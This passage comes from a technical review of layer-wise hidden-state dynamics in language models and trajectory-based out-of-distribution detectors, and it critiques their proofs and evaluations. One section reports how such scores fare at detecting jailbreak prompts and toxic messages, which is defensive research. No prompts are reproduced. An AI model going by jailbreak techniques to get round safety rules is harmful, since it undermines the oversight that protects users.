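The grown models are ordinary transformers with normalisation before each sublayer, so that design does not make weak late layers inevitable, though it does seem to make them likely under standard training.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with versions further trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. (This is a different Hu from the one who measured saturation layers.) They located the depth at which updates stop cancelling the state and begin to reinforce it. In 35 of 36 combinations of model and task, this depth was between 56% and 75% of the way through the network. It did not consistently increase with model size or with training to reason at length.

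Their other measures, which used the logit lens, placed the transition much later and were less stable. For the smallest reasoning model, one of these measures placed it at layer 20 on one task, layer 24 on another and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. Even so, the sign of the updates suggests that pretraining largely fixes how a model divides its work between layers.

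Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. In individual problems, the late layers had become much more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer, although the effect had at first appeared to apply to later tokens in general. Researchers studying fine-tuned models could easily mistake such a local effect for a general change in how the model uses its depth, especially if the answers are short.

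Training small models on arithmetic from scratch had a larger effect. A model trained to predict both the questions and the answers made little use of its second half, while one trained to predict only the answers used significantly more of its layers. The researchers suggest that predicting a question takes up capacity because the numbers in it are unpredictable. MoEUT, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, used more of its depth even when it had to predict the questions. These results come from inspecting four problems by hand, so they are suggestive at best.

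Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from Mamba and RWKV, two non-transformer designs that do not use standard attention. Mamba kept 90% of its average score and RWKV kept 73%. The Mamba figure overstates its robustness, because the full model scored only 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Removing layers could therefore barely lower that score.

The training procedure can also affect how the change between adjacent layers varies with depth. In the grown models, the relative change made by attention rose within each four-layer block in the middle of the network and dropped at the start of the next. The highest peak came at the end of the second-to-last block. A late rise of this kind comes from how layers were added to the model, and it would appear on familiar text as well.

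## Arithmetic problems like and unlike the training set: the 2024 evidence for early stabilisation

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on word problems from MultiArith, then measured the change at each of its 32 layers on new MultiArith problems and on problems from ten other collections. They found a rise in the late layers that lasted only when a problem was unlike the fine-tuning data, whereas a rise that training builds into a model should appear on any text.

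MultiArith's 600 problems come in blocks of 100, and the problems within each block need similar operations. The first block mixes addition and subtraction, for example, and the second mixes addition and multiplication. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the first 60 problems of each block and tested it on the other 40, giving 360 training problems and 240 test problems. The model had therefore practised every kind of problem in the ID test set.

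Wang and colleagues class five of the ten OOD sets as far shift and five as near shift. The far-shift sets come from MATH and cover algebra, geometry, counting and probability, number theory, and precalculus. The near-shift sets are GSM8K, SVAMP, AddSub, SingleEq and SingleOp, which contain word problems like MultiArith's but need different numbers of steps or different knowledge.

### The curve

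The model first generated an answer to each problem. At each layer l, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the output tokens into one vector, y_l, and measured the length of y_l − y_(l-1). This length was small until about layer 20 and then rose. For ID problems it fell after a few layers, but for OOD problems it stayed high.

Wang and colleagues infer that on familiar problems the model does most of its reasoning by the middle-to-late layers and then makes only simple adjustments. They suggest that on unfamiliar problems it still has no accurate answer at that depth and switches more or less at random to the kind of output it has learned to give, a number.

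The curve shows only how far the vector moves, so testing this interpretation would require decoding the late states or removing the late layers.

The two versions of the paper also differ on what the curve measures. The conference version gives it as Euclidean length. The preprint, *Trajectory Volatility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives it as the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate. The updates (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have Euclidean length 2, but their L1 norms are 2 and 4. If the curve shows the L1 norm, a late drop could mean that the updates became concentrated in fewer coordinates without getting shorter.

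### Pattern collapse

The researchers attribute the value of trajectories to what they call pattern collapse. Mathematical answers are short strings of digits and symbols, so very different problems can have the same answer. For example, "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Different answers can also share most of their tokens, as "2822" and "8122/8" do when a tokenizer splits them into single characters. A translated Bible verse and a translated news report have much less in common.

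If the states for different problems start far apart and end in one dense region, it is hard to tell from the endpoints which problem the model was solving. Wang and colleagues argue that the paths are then more likely to differ, which would make the path more useful than the endpoint for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The curve partly fits this argument, because a state that is still far from the answer region at layer 25 has to move further in the remaining layers than one that is already there.

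But a shared endpoint does not determine how much each path changes along the way. On a number line, the paths 0, 2, 4 and 8, 6, 4 start at different points and end at the same one, and each has two steps of length 2.

The evidence for pattern collapse is also indirect. The researchers turned the questions and answers into vectors with SimCSE, a separate model for comparing sentences, and projected the vectors onto a plane. The mathematical answers overlapped more than the translations did. This shows that SimCSE gives the mathematical answers similar vectors, but it doesn't show where Llama 2's own trajectories end.

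In an appendix, they tested whether writing out the solution steps would undo the collapse. They used each of the five MATH subjects in turn as the ID set and scored the other subjects by how far their outputs, now including the steps, were from that set. AUROC still ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on the pair of subjects. They conclude that written reasoning does not solve the problem. But full solutions vary much more than bare numbers, so the result may instead mean that pattern collapse was not the main reason output distance worked poorly.

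### The theorem and its proof

The paper also includes an attempted proof that pattern collapse makes paths easier to tell apart. A problem's volatility, V, is the average absolute change per layer in each coordinate. According to the theorem, two problems are more likely to have different values of V if their paths end at the same point, as in mathematics, than if their endpoints are scattered, as in translation.

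The theorem assumes that the states at different layers are independent draws from a uniform distribution over the whole space. In residual networks the states are far from independent, because the state at layer 19 is usually close to the state at layer 20. There is also no uniform probability distribution over an infinite space.

Replacing the uniform distribution with an ordinary continuous one, such as a normal distribution, would not fix the inequality. Two independent continuous quantities differ with probability 1, so any two problems would differ in V whether or not their paths ended at the same point.

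The proof in the appendix writes the difference between two paths' volatilities in one coordinate as Ax + b. Here x lists the starting points and turning points of both paths, A is a row of fixed coefficients, and b depends on the endpoints. The volatilities are equal when Ax = −b. The proof assumes that the numbers of turning points in the two paths are both even or both odd. Under that assumption, b is zero if the paths end at the same point, and the condition becomes Ax = 0.

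The appendix concludes that Ax = −b has a larger set of solutions than Ax = 0, so that equal volatilities are more likely when endpoints differ. But for any b, the solutions of Ax = −b are those of Ax = 0 shifted by a constant. In a plane, for instance, x₁ − x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 1 are parallel lines, and neither is larger. The proof therefore shows how to rewrite the volatilities but does not establish the claimed inequality.

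Even a correct version of the theorem would not be evidence for or against early stabilisation, because it compares mathematics with translation, not familiar problems with unfamiliar ones or early layers with late ones.

### From the curve to the TV Score

The simplest detector would average the lengths of the changes shown in the curve. Wang and colleagues worried that abnormal changes in a few coordinates would dominate such an average. They therefore averaged the jumps in squared Mahalanobis distance from the ID states, D_l², instead:

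TV = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ |D_l² − D_(l-1)²|, summed over l = 2, …, L

Suppose a network has three layers and each state is a single number. The ID states have means of 0, 2 and 5 at the three layers and variances of 1, 1 and 4. Three problems, A, B and C, then have these scores:

| Problem | States | Change into layer 3 | Squared distances | TV Score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 7 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
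| B | 2, 5, 5 | 0 | 4, 9, 0 | 7 | 1.3 |
| C | 3, 5, 11 | 6 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 1.8 |

For B, the distance jumps by 5 and then by 9, an average of 7. B has the highest TV Score even though its state does not change in the last layer. C is three standard deviations from the ID mean at every layer, but its TV Score is zero because that distance stays constant.

The last column shows a variant that the researchers call differential smoothing. In its simplest form, it replaces each state with the change to the next one, y_(l+1) − y_l. The reference becomes a normal distribution with mean μ_(l+1) − μ_l and variance Σ_l + Σ_(l+1), and the rest of the calculation stays the same. B's changes are 3 and 0, while the ID means change by 2 and 3. The variances are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 4 = 5, so the squared distances are 1²/2 = 0.5 and 3²/5 = 1.8, and the smoothed score is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. Higher orders repeat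 the differencing, and the researchers tried orders one to five.

Adding the variances again treats neighbouring layers as independent. If two layers each have a variance of 4 and their states have a correlation of 0.95, the change between them has a variance of 0.4, but the formula gives 8. The smoothed score would then understate how unusual an update is by a factor of 20 in squared distance.

The pseudocode in the appendix averages the distances instead of the jumps between them, which would give A, B and C scores of 1, 4.3 and 9. This is probably a mistake, because the paper's equations and the instructions published with the code (Alsace08, *OOD-Math-Reasoning*) both describe averaging the absolute differences.

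### How well the score detected unfamiliar problems

Wang and colleagues compared the TV Score with five existing methods. Three use the model's output probabilities: the average probability of the output tokens, perplexity, and a version that randomly disables parts of the network. The other two measure Mahalanobis distance from the ID set at only the first or only the last layer. These are the AUROC values, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five datasets in each group:

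| Method | Llama 2, far | Llama 2, near | GPT-2 XL, far | GPT-2 XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 85.64 | 59.35 | 80.82 | 73.74 |
| First-layer distance | 75.89 | 60.33 | 86.26 | 83.22 |
| Last-layer distance | 74.86 | 44.50 | 77.95 | 79.28 |
| TV Score | 98.76 | 92.64 | 93.47 | 94.86 |
| Smoothed TV Score | 93.25 | 56.99 | 96.54 | 94.19 |

The TV Score did better than every existing method in all four columns. Its advantage was greatest for Llama 2 on near-shift problems, where no existing method was much better than chance.

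Each comparison used the 240 ID test problems and an equal number of randomly drawn OOD problems, and the researchers repeated the draw 1,000 times. The TV Score's standard deviations were below 0.4 in all four columns. They measure variation from the choice of OOD problems, but not from different fine-tuning runs or sets of ID problems.

The near-shift average also masks a poor result on AddSub. At the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD problems, the TV Score on Llama 2 wrongly flagged 5% of ID problems in the far-shift tests and 28% in the near-shift tests. The rate was over 80% for AddSub and below 20% for the other near-shift sets. AddSub consists of additions and subtractions, as does the first block of MultiArith, so it may most resemble the fine-tuning data. If so, this failure supports the score, since nearly familiar problems should be hard to separate from familiar ones.

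The researchers also chose a threshold from one sample of problems and applied it to the remaining OOD problems. It flagged 99% of the precalculus problems as OOD, 96% of SingleOp and 74% of AddSub. First-layer distance did slightly better on AddSub, at 79%. These percentages cover only OOD problems, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

Smoothing helped GPT-2 XL on far-shift problems but brought Llama 2 close to chance on near-shift ones. Even this result overstates the smoothed score's performance, because the researchers reported the best of the five orders. Wang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps small models more because their trajectories are more erratic. The failure on Llama 2 also matters for early stabilisation because the order-one smoothed score compares the layers' updates with typical ID updates, which makes it closer to the curve than the plain TV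 Score is. For Llama 2, the method closer to the curve was the one that failed on near-shift problems, though the mistaken variances may be to blame.

Wang and colleagues also conclude from their proof that deeper networks should give more stable detection, and they cite the good results of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The plain TV Score results do not clearly support this, since the average AUROC over the two groups is 0.94 for GPT-2 XL and 0.96 for the shallower Llama 2.

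### The score does not test the late-layer claim

The TV Score averages 31 jumps in Llama 2, and most of them come before the ID and OOD curves separate. It could distinguish the two groups just as well if they differed only in the first ten layers. It also measures changes in the state's distance from the ID set, and these can be large even when the state barely moves, as problem B shows. An AUROC of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence that something along the trajectory separates MultiArith from MATH problems, but it doesn't show that the states for unfamiliar problems keep changing in the late layers.

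A direct test would rank problems by the length of the update in layers 25 to 32 alone, rank them again using layers 1 to 20, and compare the two rankings. If the early-stabilisation hypothesis is right, the late layers should give a high AUROC. If the early layers gave a similar AUROC, the late layers would have no special role in detection.

### A weak link with correct answers

If the late change reflects unfinished reasoning, problems with high TV Scores should tend to have wrong answers. The researchers counted an answer as right if the correct number appeared anywhere in the output, then measured how correctness correlated with the TV Score across ID and OOD problems together. The Spearman rank correlations were weak, at 0.147 (far shift) and 0.158 (near shift) for Llama 2, and 0.123 and 0.146 for GPT-2 XL. Those for the existing methods were weaker, averaging at most 0.115.

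These correlations are surprisingly low. If Llama 2 had solved most MultiArith problems and few MATH problems, a score that separated the two sets almost perfectly would have correlated strongly with correctness. If the score is unrelated to correctness within each set, a correlation of 0.147 implies that the model's accuracy on the two sets differed by at most about 17 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the models performed poorly on mathematical reasoning. If the fine-tuned Llama 2 got many of the ID problems wrong, the drop in its late change cannot mean that it had finished reasoning accurately about them. The correlation could also be low because, within each set, right answers had higher scores than wrong ones, which would be another problem for the interpretation. Reporting accuracy separately for the two sets would distinguish these possibilities.

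### Other differences between the two groups

The ID and OOD problems differ in more than familiarity. Some of the other differences could produce the gap in the curve, and the appendices test few of them.

The researchers classified a dataset as OOD partly because the base model failed on it, so their choice of OOD sets depends partly on difficulty. Their table of the base models' results omits MultiArith, so readers cannot tell whether it would also have counted as OOD before fine-tuning. However, the score cannot simply measure how hard a problem is for people, because it flagged nearly all the one-step problems in SingleOp.

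The curve may also reflect which tokens are in the model's output. Answers in MultiArith have the form "40.0", so fine-tuning teaches the model to add a decimal point and a zero to whole numbers. These tokens are easy to predict, and the later tokens of an answer tend to settle at earlier layers, at least when models recall facts. If ID outputs contain a larger share of such tokens, the average change across the output could fall early even if the state that determines the first digit keeps changing until the last layer.

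The two groups may also have produced outputs of different lengths, since the published code allows up to 16 output tokens, several times as many as "40.0" needs. Averaging the states over more tokens tends to shrink the measured change, so longer OOD outputs would have hidden part of the gap, while longer ID outputs could have helped create it. Saghir later found that matching texts by length considerably changed the results of an input-token version of the score. The appendix's experiment with written solutions does not address this problem, because it tests output distance instead of the curve or the TV Score. Measuring the change at the position that predicts the first digit would avoid both the length and formatting problems.

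Neither version of the curve divides the change by the length of the state, so longer OOD states could also produce the gap. The TV Score scales each state by the variation among ID states, but this may not fully correct for differences in length. For image models, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traced the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detectors to large variations in vector length, and found that rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models.

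Some of the same researchers corrected for scale in a later paper, *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They divided the length of each change by the distance between the first and last states, because a path whose endpoints are far apart will be longer. They scaled the angles in a similar way. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average length of change was larger for right answers than for wrong ones, but the average angle was smaller. These averages cover all layers and compare right answers with wrong ones, so they do not contradict the arithmetic curve. But they do show that which group changes more can depend on whether change is measured by length or by angle.

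### What fine-tuning may have changed

Fine-tuning may have created the gap by reducing late-layer change on MultiArith's narrow type of problem while leaving the processing of other inputs mostly unchanged. GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned for 3,000 steps of 128 problems each, which repeated each training problem more than 1,000 times, compared with about 220 for Llama 2. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama 3.1, updates on ordinary text get longer through the last third of the network. The OOD curve looks like this usual pattern, and the ID curve departs from it.

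Other studies show that training after pretraining can affect both the depth at which predictions settle and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models stay further from their own final predictions until later in the network. That is the opposite of what happened on MultiArith, but it shows that pretraining does not fix the depth of settling. For image models, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that how well Mahalanobis detectors perform can vary substantially with the fine-tuning method.

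Plotting the curves for the base Llama 2 on the same problems would help identify the cause. If the base model already changed less in the late layers on MultiArith, the cause would be something about the problems themselves. If the gap appeared only after fine-tuning, early stabilisation would be an effect of training on the ID set and might not extend to text that a model saw only in pretraining.

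### A better-controlled test in the appendix

An experiment with multiple-choice questions controls best for several of these differences. Wang and colleagues took eight high-school subjects from MMLU, including mathematics, physics, geography and psychology. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on one subject at a time and treated the other seven as OOD. Each subject was therefore familiar in one run and unfamiliar in the others, so a score that only tracked difficulty would rank a pair of subjects correctly when the model was fine-tuned on one of them and incorrectly when it was fine-tuned on the other. Every answer was one of four letters, so outputs could differ little in length or format.

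The TV Score still separated the subjects well. According to the main text, it outperformed all the traditional methods here, but the appendix describes it as comparable to first-layer distance. It did better on some similar subjects, such as mathematics and statistics, while first-layer distance did better on physics and geography. A question's vocabulary may be enough to reveal its subject, in which case a detector does not need the later layers.

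The result is also evidence against pattern collapse as the explanation for the TV Score's success. Outputs collapse even more with only four possible answers than they do in arithmetic, so if pattern collapse were the explanation, the trajectory should have had an especially large advantage over first-layer distance. The appendix gives detection scores for this experiment but no layer-by-layer curves. Such curves would test early stabilisation more cleanly than the arithmetic ones do, because each subject could be compared across two models, one fine-tuned on that subject and one fine-tuned on something else.

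## Tests of trajectory scores on other tasks and on texts of equal length

Wang and colleagues tested the TV Score on mathematics and school-subject questions, using models they had fine-tuned on the in-distribution (ID) set. Later researchers applied it, or scores like it, to abusive messages, spam, screenshots and wrong answers. The scores usually did much worse on these tasks, and on some of them familiar inputs scored as more volatile than unfamiliar ones.

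### The TV Score on ordinary and unusual messages

Saghir ran the broadest of these tests, using five open models with 360 million to four billion parameters. The models only read each text and did not generate an answer, so this input version of the TV Score uses the states of the input tokens. Saghir fitted the score to a reference set of ordinary texts, applied it to texts held out from that set, and fixed in advance that a high score would count as OOD. The last two columns give the AUROC before and after matching the two groups by length:

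| Task | ID texts | OOD texts | Average tokens, ID and OOD | All lengths | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | non-toxic chatbot messages | toxic chatbot messages | 32 and 83 | 0.311 | 0.411 |
| Jailbreak | harmless prompts | prompts meant to defeat a chatbot's safety rules | 103 and 331 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| HateSpeech | ordinary tweets | hateful tweets | 27 and 28 | 0.395 | 0.415 |
| Spam | ordinary text messages | spam | 21 and 51 | 0.528 | 0.805 |

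(The average lengths come from the paper's first version, of April 2026, and the AUROC values from the revision of October 2026.)

If unfamiliar inputs were more volatile in general, every AUROC would be above 0.5. Before matching for length, a random jailbreak prompt had only a 30% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless prompt. After matching, Spam fits the prediction well and Jailbreak is close to chance, but toxic messages and hateful tweets still tend to have less volatile trajectories than ordinary ones. Reversing the score would not make it work across tasks, because the AUROC for Spam would fall to 0.195.

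Hateful tweets may be familiar to these models from pretraining, in which case their low volatility is expected. But this defence narrows the 2024 claim, which would then need a definition of "unfamiliar" that includes one-step arithmetic problems and excludes hateful tweets. Defining "unfamiliar" as unlike a reference set does not meet that requirement.

The models also had not been fine-tuned on the ID texts. If fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems causes early stabilisation, there is little reason to expect it here. Saghir's results therefore count most against a broad version of the claim, that any model's hidden states change more on any input unlike a chosen reference.

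### What matching by length changed

Matching the texts by length raised the AUROC by 0.28 for Spam, 0.23 for Jailbreak and 0.10 for ToxicChat, where the OOD texts were two to three times as long as the ID texts. For HateSpeech, where the lengths were almost equal, the AUROC rose by only 0.02. Longer texts therefore seem to get lower TV Scores.

Averaging over tokens would have this effect, as it does for the length of updates. If the states of all tokens varied independently around the same centre, the average state's squared distance from that centre would be about 59% smaller for a spam message of 51 tokens than for an ordinary message of 21 tokens, and the jumps in that distance from layer to layer would also be smaller. The true effect should be weaker because tokens in a real text are not independent.

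The matched figure for Spam, 0.805, covers only unusually short spam and unusually long ordinary messages. These may differ from the rest in more than length, so a length-corrected detector might not score 0.805 on all messages.

### Drift in right and wrong answers

A different trajectory score leads to the opposite conclusion about which inputs should change more. In *D2HScore*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set out to detect wrong answers and found that these were associated with too little change across layers.

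Their measure of change, called drift, uses only the tokens that matter most to the answer. At each layer l, they rank the tokens of the model's response by how much attention the last token pays to them, keep a top percentage of these, and average their hidden states into one vector, k_l. Drift is the average Euclidean distance between these vectors at neighbouring layers:

Drift = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ ‖k_(l+1) − k_l‖, summed over l = 1, …, L − 1

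The full D²HScore adds a second quantity, dispersion, which is how far the response's token states lie from their mean within each layer, averaged over all layers. Ding and colleagues rescale the two quantities and weight them equally.

They tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, scientific theorems, exam questions, reading comprehension, and mathematics problems in French and Japanese. Here AUROC is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it was 0.76 for drift alone. On the reading-comprehension test Belebele, drift alone gave these results next to dispersion and the combined score:

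| Model | Drift | Dispersion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Ding and colleagues argue that a model must keep refining the important tokens from layer to layer to reach a sound answer, so a trajectory that hardly moves is a sign of failure. Wang and colleagues had instead interpreted continued change in the late layers as a sign that the model had not found an answer.

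Unfamiliar problems could produce more change than familiar ones even if, among problems from the same collection, those the model gets wrong produce less change than those it gets right. This would help explain why the TV Score correlated so weakly with correctness in the arithmetic experiments. Ding and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers, so their result does not directly contradict a claim about familiarity, but it does make a large change harder to treat as a general sign of unfinished reasoning.

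Drift is closer to the 2024 curve than the TV Score is in that it uses the Euclidean length of the change. In Llama 3.1, the longest updates on ordinary text come in the last third of the network, so the late layers may contribute the most to the average even though the formula weights every layer equally.

Drift can be large even when no token's hidden state changes, because the selection of tokens may differ between layers. Suppose a response has three tokens with the states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and no layer changes them. If one layer selects the first two tokens and the next selects the first and third, the average moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The drift is about 1.4, all of it from attention selecting different tokens. Testing whether the hidden states settled would require the same calculation with a fixed set of tokens.

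Ding and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers without matching their lengths, and responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long. If wrong answers tended to be longer, averaging over more tokens could lower their drift.

Saghir found that text length strongly affected the performance of an input version of the D²HScore on Spam. On the data used to develop the method, the AUROC was 0.919 before matching texts by length and 0.530 after. On the same task, matching raised the TV Score's AUROC from 0.528 to 0.805. Someone who compared the two scores without controlling for length would therefore have chosen the D²HScore and rejected the TV Score.

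Massive activations may be one reason for the D²HScore's fall. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, the longest hidden state had a length of about 6,700, compared with an average of about 485. If each message contains one such state, far from all the others, that state contributes less than half as much to dispersion in a 51-token message as in a 21-token one. Long spam messages would then have low dispersion simply because they are long, and Ding and colleagues treat low dispersion as suspicious.

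### Nine features that separate the groups and rank them backwards

Most of Saghir's paper is about a separate score built from nine features of the trajectory. Four measure how much the hidden state turns between neighbouring layers, including one for the late layers. Two measure how the spread of a text's token states changes with depth, and two compare what the attention and feed-forward sublayers contribute. The ninth is the cosine similarity between neighbouring states about a sixth of the way through the network.

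Saghir used these features to train a linear classifier on labelled examples of both groups, and also fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the ID texts alone, treating the most distant texts as OOD. On held-out, length-matched HateSpeech inputs, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.644 and the distance score 0.444. ToxicChat showed the same contrast. The features therefore contain some information about which tweets are hateful, but the distance score ranks the hateful tweets as slightly more ordinary than the others.

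People who want a detector usually have plenty of ordinary inputs but do not know what the unusual ones will look like. Only the distance score suits this situation, because people cannot train a classifier without labelled examples of the unusual inputs.

To check whether the reversal was limited to the first four tasks, Saghir fixed the procedure and applied it to two new ones. The reversal occurred again on both, with an AUROC of 0.467 on Civil Comments, where the OOD texts are toxic comments from news sites, and 0.435 on ironic tweets. The distance score worked much better when the groups differed in topic. Its AUROC was 0.792 on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopaedia entries, and 0.687 on AG News, where world news was the ID class and science and technology news the OOD class.

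Topic may be easier because each topic has its own vocabulary and typical phrasing, while an ironic tweet can use the same words as a sincere one. Four results are too few to establish this, especially since Spam and Jailbreak don't clearly belong to either category.

The reversals also appeared only in the revised paper. In the first version, a distance score on nine features had an AUROC of 0.605 on HateSpeech and 0.580 on ToxicChat, both above chance. Saghir chose those features by starting with 21 and removing the ones that did not improve the distance score's AUROC, which requires labels for both groups. In the revision, the main reversals persisted with other selections of features and other models. Scores this close to 0.5 are evidently sensitive to the details of the test, so the exact size of any one of them is weak evidence.

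### Distance from the centre and spread within the group

A group can be different from the reference set and still lie closer to its centre on average. For a group of inputs with mean m and covariance matrix S, and a reference set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is

average D² = (m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹S)

The first term depends on how far the group's centre is from the reference centre. The second term grows with the spread of the group around its own centre. Here tr means the sum of the diagonal entries.

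Suppose there is only one feature. Four ID texts have the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and four OOD texts have the values 0, 2, 2 and 2. The OOD texts tend to have higher values, and ranking by the value itself gives an AUROC of 0.69. But a distance score ranks them by how far they are from the ID mean of 0. The average squared distance (leaving out the division by the ID variance, which does not affect the ranking) is 5 for the ID texts and 3 for the OOD texts:

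| Group | Centre term | Spread term | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| OOD | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Ranking by distance gives an AUROC of 0.375. The OOD texts lie away from the centre, but they are so similar to one another that few are as far out as the extreme ID texts.

Saghir found this pattern in the reversed tasks. In ToxicChat, the centre term was about 0.73 higher for toxic messages than for ordinary ones, but the spread term was about 2.44 lower, so the toxic messages' average squared distance was 1.71 lower. With nine features, texts that resemble the reference set should have an average squared distance of about 9, so this is a drop of roughly a fifth.

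Saghir tested whether the narrow spread alone causes the reversed rankings by giving both groups the same spread, keeping each group's centre where it was and rescaling the texts around it. This should correct every reversed ranking if the narrow spread is the whole cause, but it improved the ranking on some tasks and made it worse on others. The method uses the labels, so it could not serve as a detector.

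Part of the reason may be that equalising the spread can affect an average and a ranking differently. In the one-feature example, if the OOD texts are stretched around their centre to match the spread of the ID texts, their values become −2.4, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.8. Their average squared distance rises to 7.25, well above the ID average of 5, but the AUROC rises only to 0.5. Equalising can also hurt when the OOD group is more varied, since it removes part of what made those texts look distant.

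This analysis concerns the nine-feature score, but the TV Score could be vulnerable in the same way because it also uses distances from an ID reference. A reference class such as "all non-toxic messages" is very broad, and a particular kind of abuse may be much more uniform. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, the reference set was probably narrow and the far-shift problems were varied, which favours any score based on distance.

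That cannot fully explain the 2024 results, because the TV Score also separated MMLU subjects from one another when each served in turn as the ID set. But fine-tuning a new model on each subject may have made the trajectories for that subject more uniform. Training on a broad set of mathematics problems and treating MultiArith as OOD would show how much the score depends on a narrow ID set.

### Computer-use agents

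One later test, in *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), did fine-tune the model on the ID set. The paper studies agents that look at a screenshot, read an instruction and choose an action, such as tapping a button. The researchers want such an agent to stop and ask for help when a task is outside its competence, since a wrong tap could, for example, reset someone's phone.

They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on tasks from more than 70 Android apps. Held-out tasks from the same collection were ID. The OOD tasks came from eight other datasets, four for smartphones, two for desktop computers and two for web browsers. These are the AUROC values of the TV Score and some alternatives:

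| Score | Smartphone | Computer | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Score | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hidden state at the last layer | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Hidden state at the best single layer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the output | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

When the TV Score threshold was set so that the agent would accept 95% of familiar tasks, the agent would also accept 98% of unfamiliar smartphone tasks, 85% of unfamiliar computer tasks and 89% of unfamiliar web tasks. With a random score, it would accept 95% of each.

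Finding the best single layer requires labelled OOD examples, so the comparison favours the single layer. The best layer was the ninth of 28 in four of the eight datasets. Still, the hidden states clearly contained information about which tasks were unfamiliar, and the TV Score did not capture it. Its AUROC on the computer tasks was only 0.60, even though desktop screenshots should be easy to tell from phone screenshots.

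Wu and colleagues suggest that the TV Score fails because these agents reason in much the same way on every task, so their trajectories hardly differ. They show that the scores of ID and OOD tasks overlap, which the poor AUROC already implies, but they did not test this explanation.

The result also fits poorly with the pattern-collapse argument that the path should reveal more than the endpoint when outputs are very similar. An agent chooses its actions from a short list, and most ID and OOD tasks were mixed together in Wu and colleagues' plot of the final states. Yet the TV Score did worse than the last layer alone on the computer and web tasks.

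GEM, the method Wu and colleagues propose, uses the states from one layer that encodes the input, not the path. It measures each state's distance from the centre of the ID set and models the typical distances as a mixture of several bell curves. A task counts as familiar only if its distance falls within a band around the middle of one of the curves. GEM classified every task correctly in five of the eight datasets.

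Unlike an ordinary distance score, GEM uses bands, so it can flag a task for being unusually *close* to the centre. It would therefore detect a compact group of OOD tasks that sits inside the ID set. In the one-feature example above, a text with the value 0 is nearer the centre than any ID text, so a rule that flags only large distances would rate it as the most ordinary text.

### Where in the network the groups differ

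As in the arithmetic experiments, these scores are averaged over the whole network, so neither the low AUROC values nor the good result on Spam shows whether the groups differ in the late layers. None of these studies plots the length of the update at each layer as Wang and colleagues did.

The first version of Saghir's paper has some results by depth. For each of the 28 layers of the smallest Qwen3 model, Saghir calculated seven statistics, including the length of the update and the cosine similarity between neighbouring states, and measured how strongly each differed between ID and OOD texts. These are the shares of the total difference found in the early, middle and late layers:

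| Task | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| Jailbreak | 38% | 37% | 26% |
| HateSpeech | 61% | 20% | 18% |
| Spam | 45% | 28% | 28% |

The early layers account for the largest share in every task, which would be unexpected if the network processed familiar and unfamiliar texts alike until its late layers. However, the shares combine several statistics and ignore which group had the higher value. Saghir describes matching texts by length for the AUROC values but not for these differences, so text length may explain some of them. The Jailbreak results are also inconsistent, since one table places the strongest difference at layer 16, while another lists layers 23 to 26 among the top five but not layer 16.

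Some of the first version's results give more support to a difference in the late layers. Two features measure how often the state turned more than usual, and one of them covers only the second half of the network. Their average length-matched AUROC was 0.57 for ToxicChat, 0.63 for Jailbreak, 0.59 for HateSpeech and 0.70 for Spam. Saghir reports only this average and defines the other feature in two different ways, so it is hard to say how much the late layers contribute to these scores.

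The most direct comparison is between the two halves of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. A score based on the total change over the first 18 layers separated jailbreak prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while the change over the last 18 layers gave 0.62. For ToxicChat the two halves were about equal, at 0.55 and 0.56. These values are from before length matching, and the jailbreak prompts were on average more than three times as long as the harmless ones, so the first half may have done better partly because early changes correlate well with length.

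## How sharply layers respond to inputs unlike the fine-tuning data

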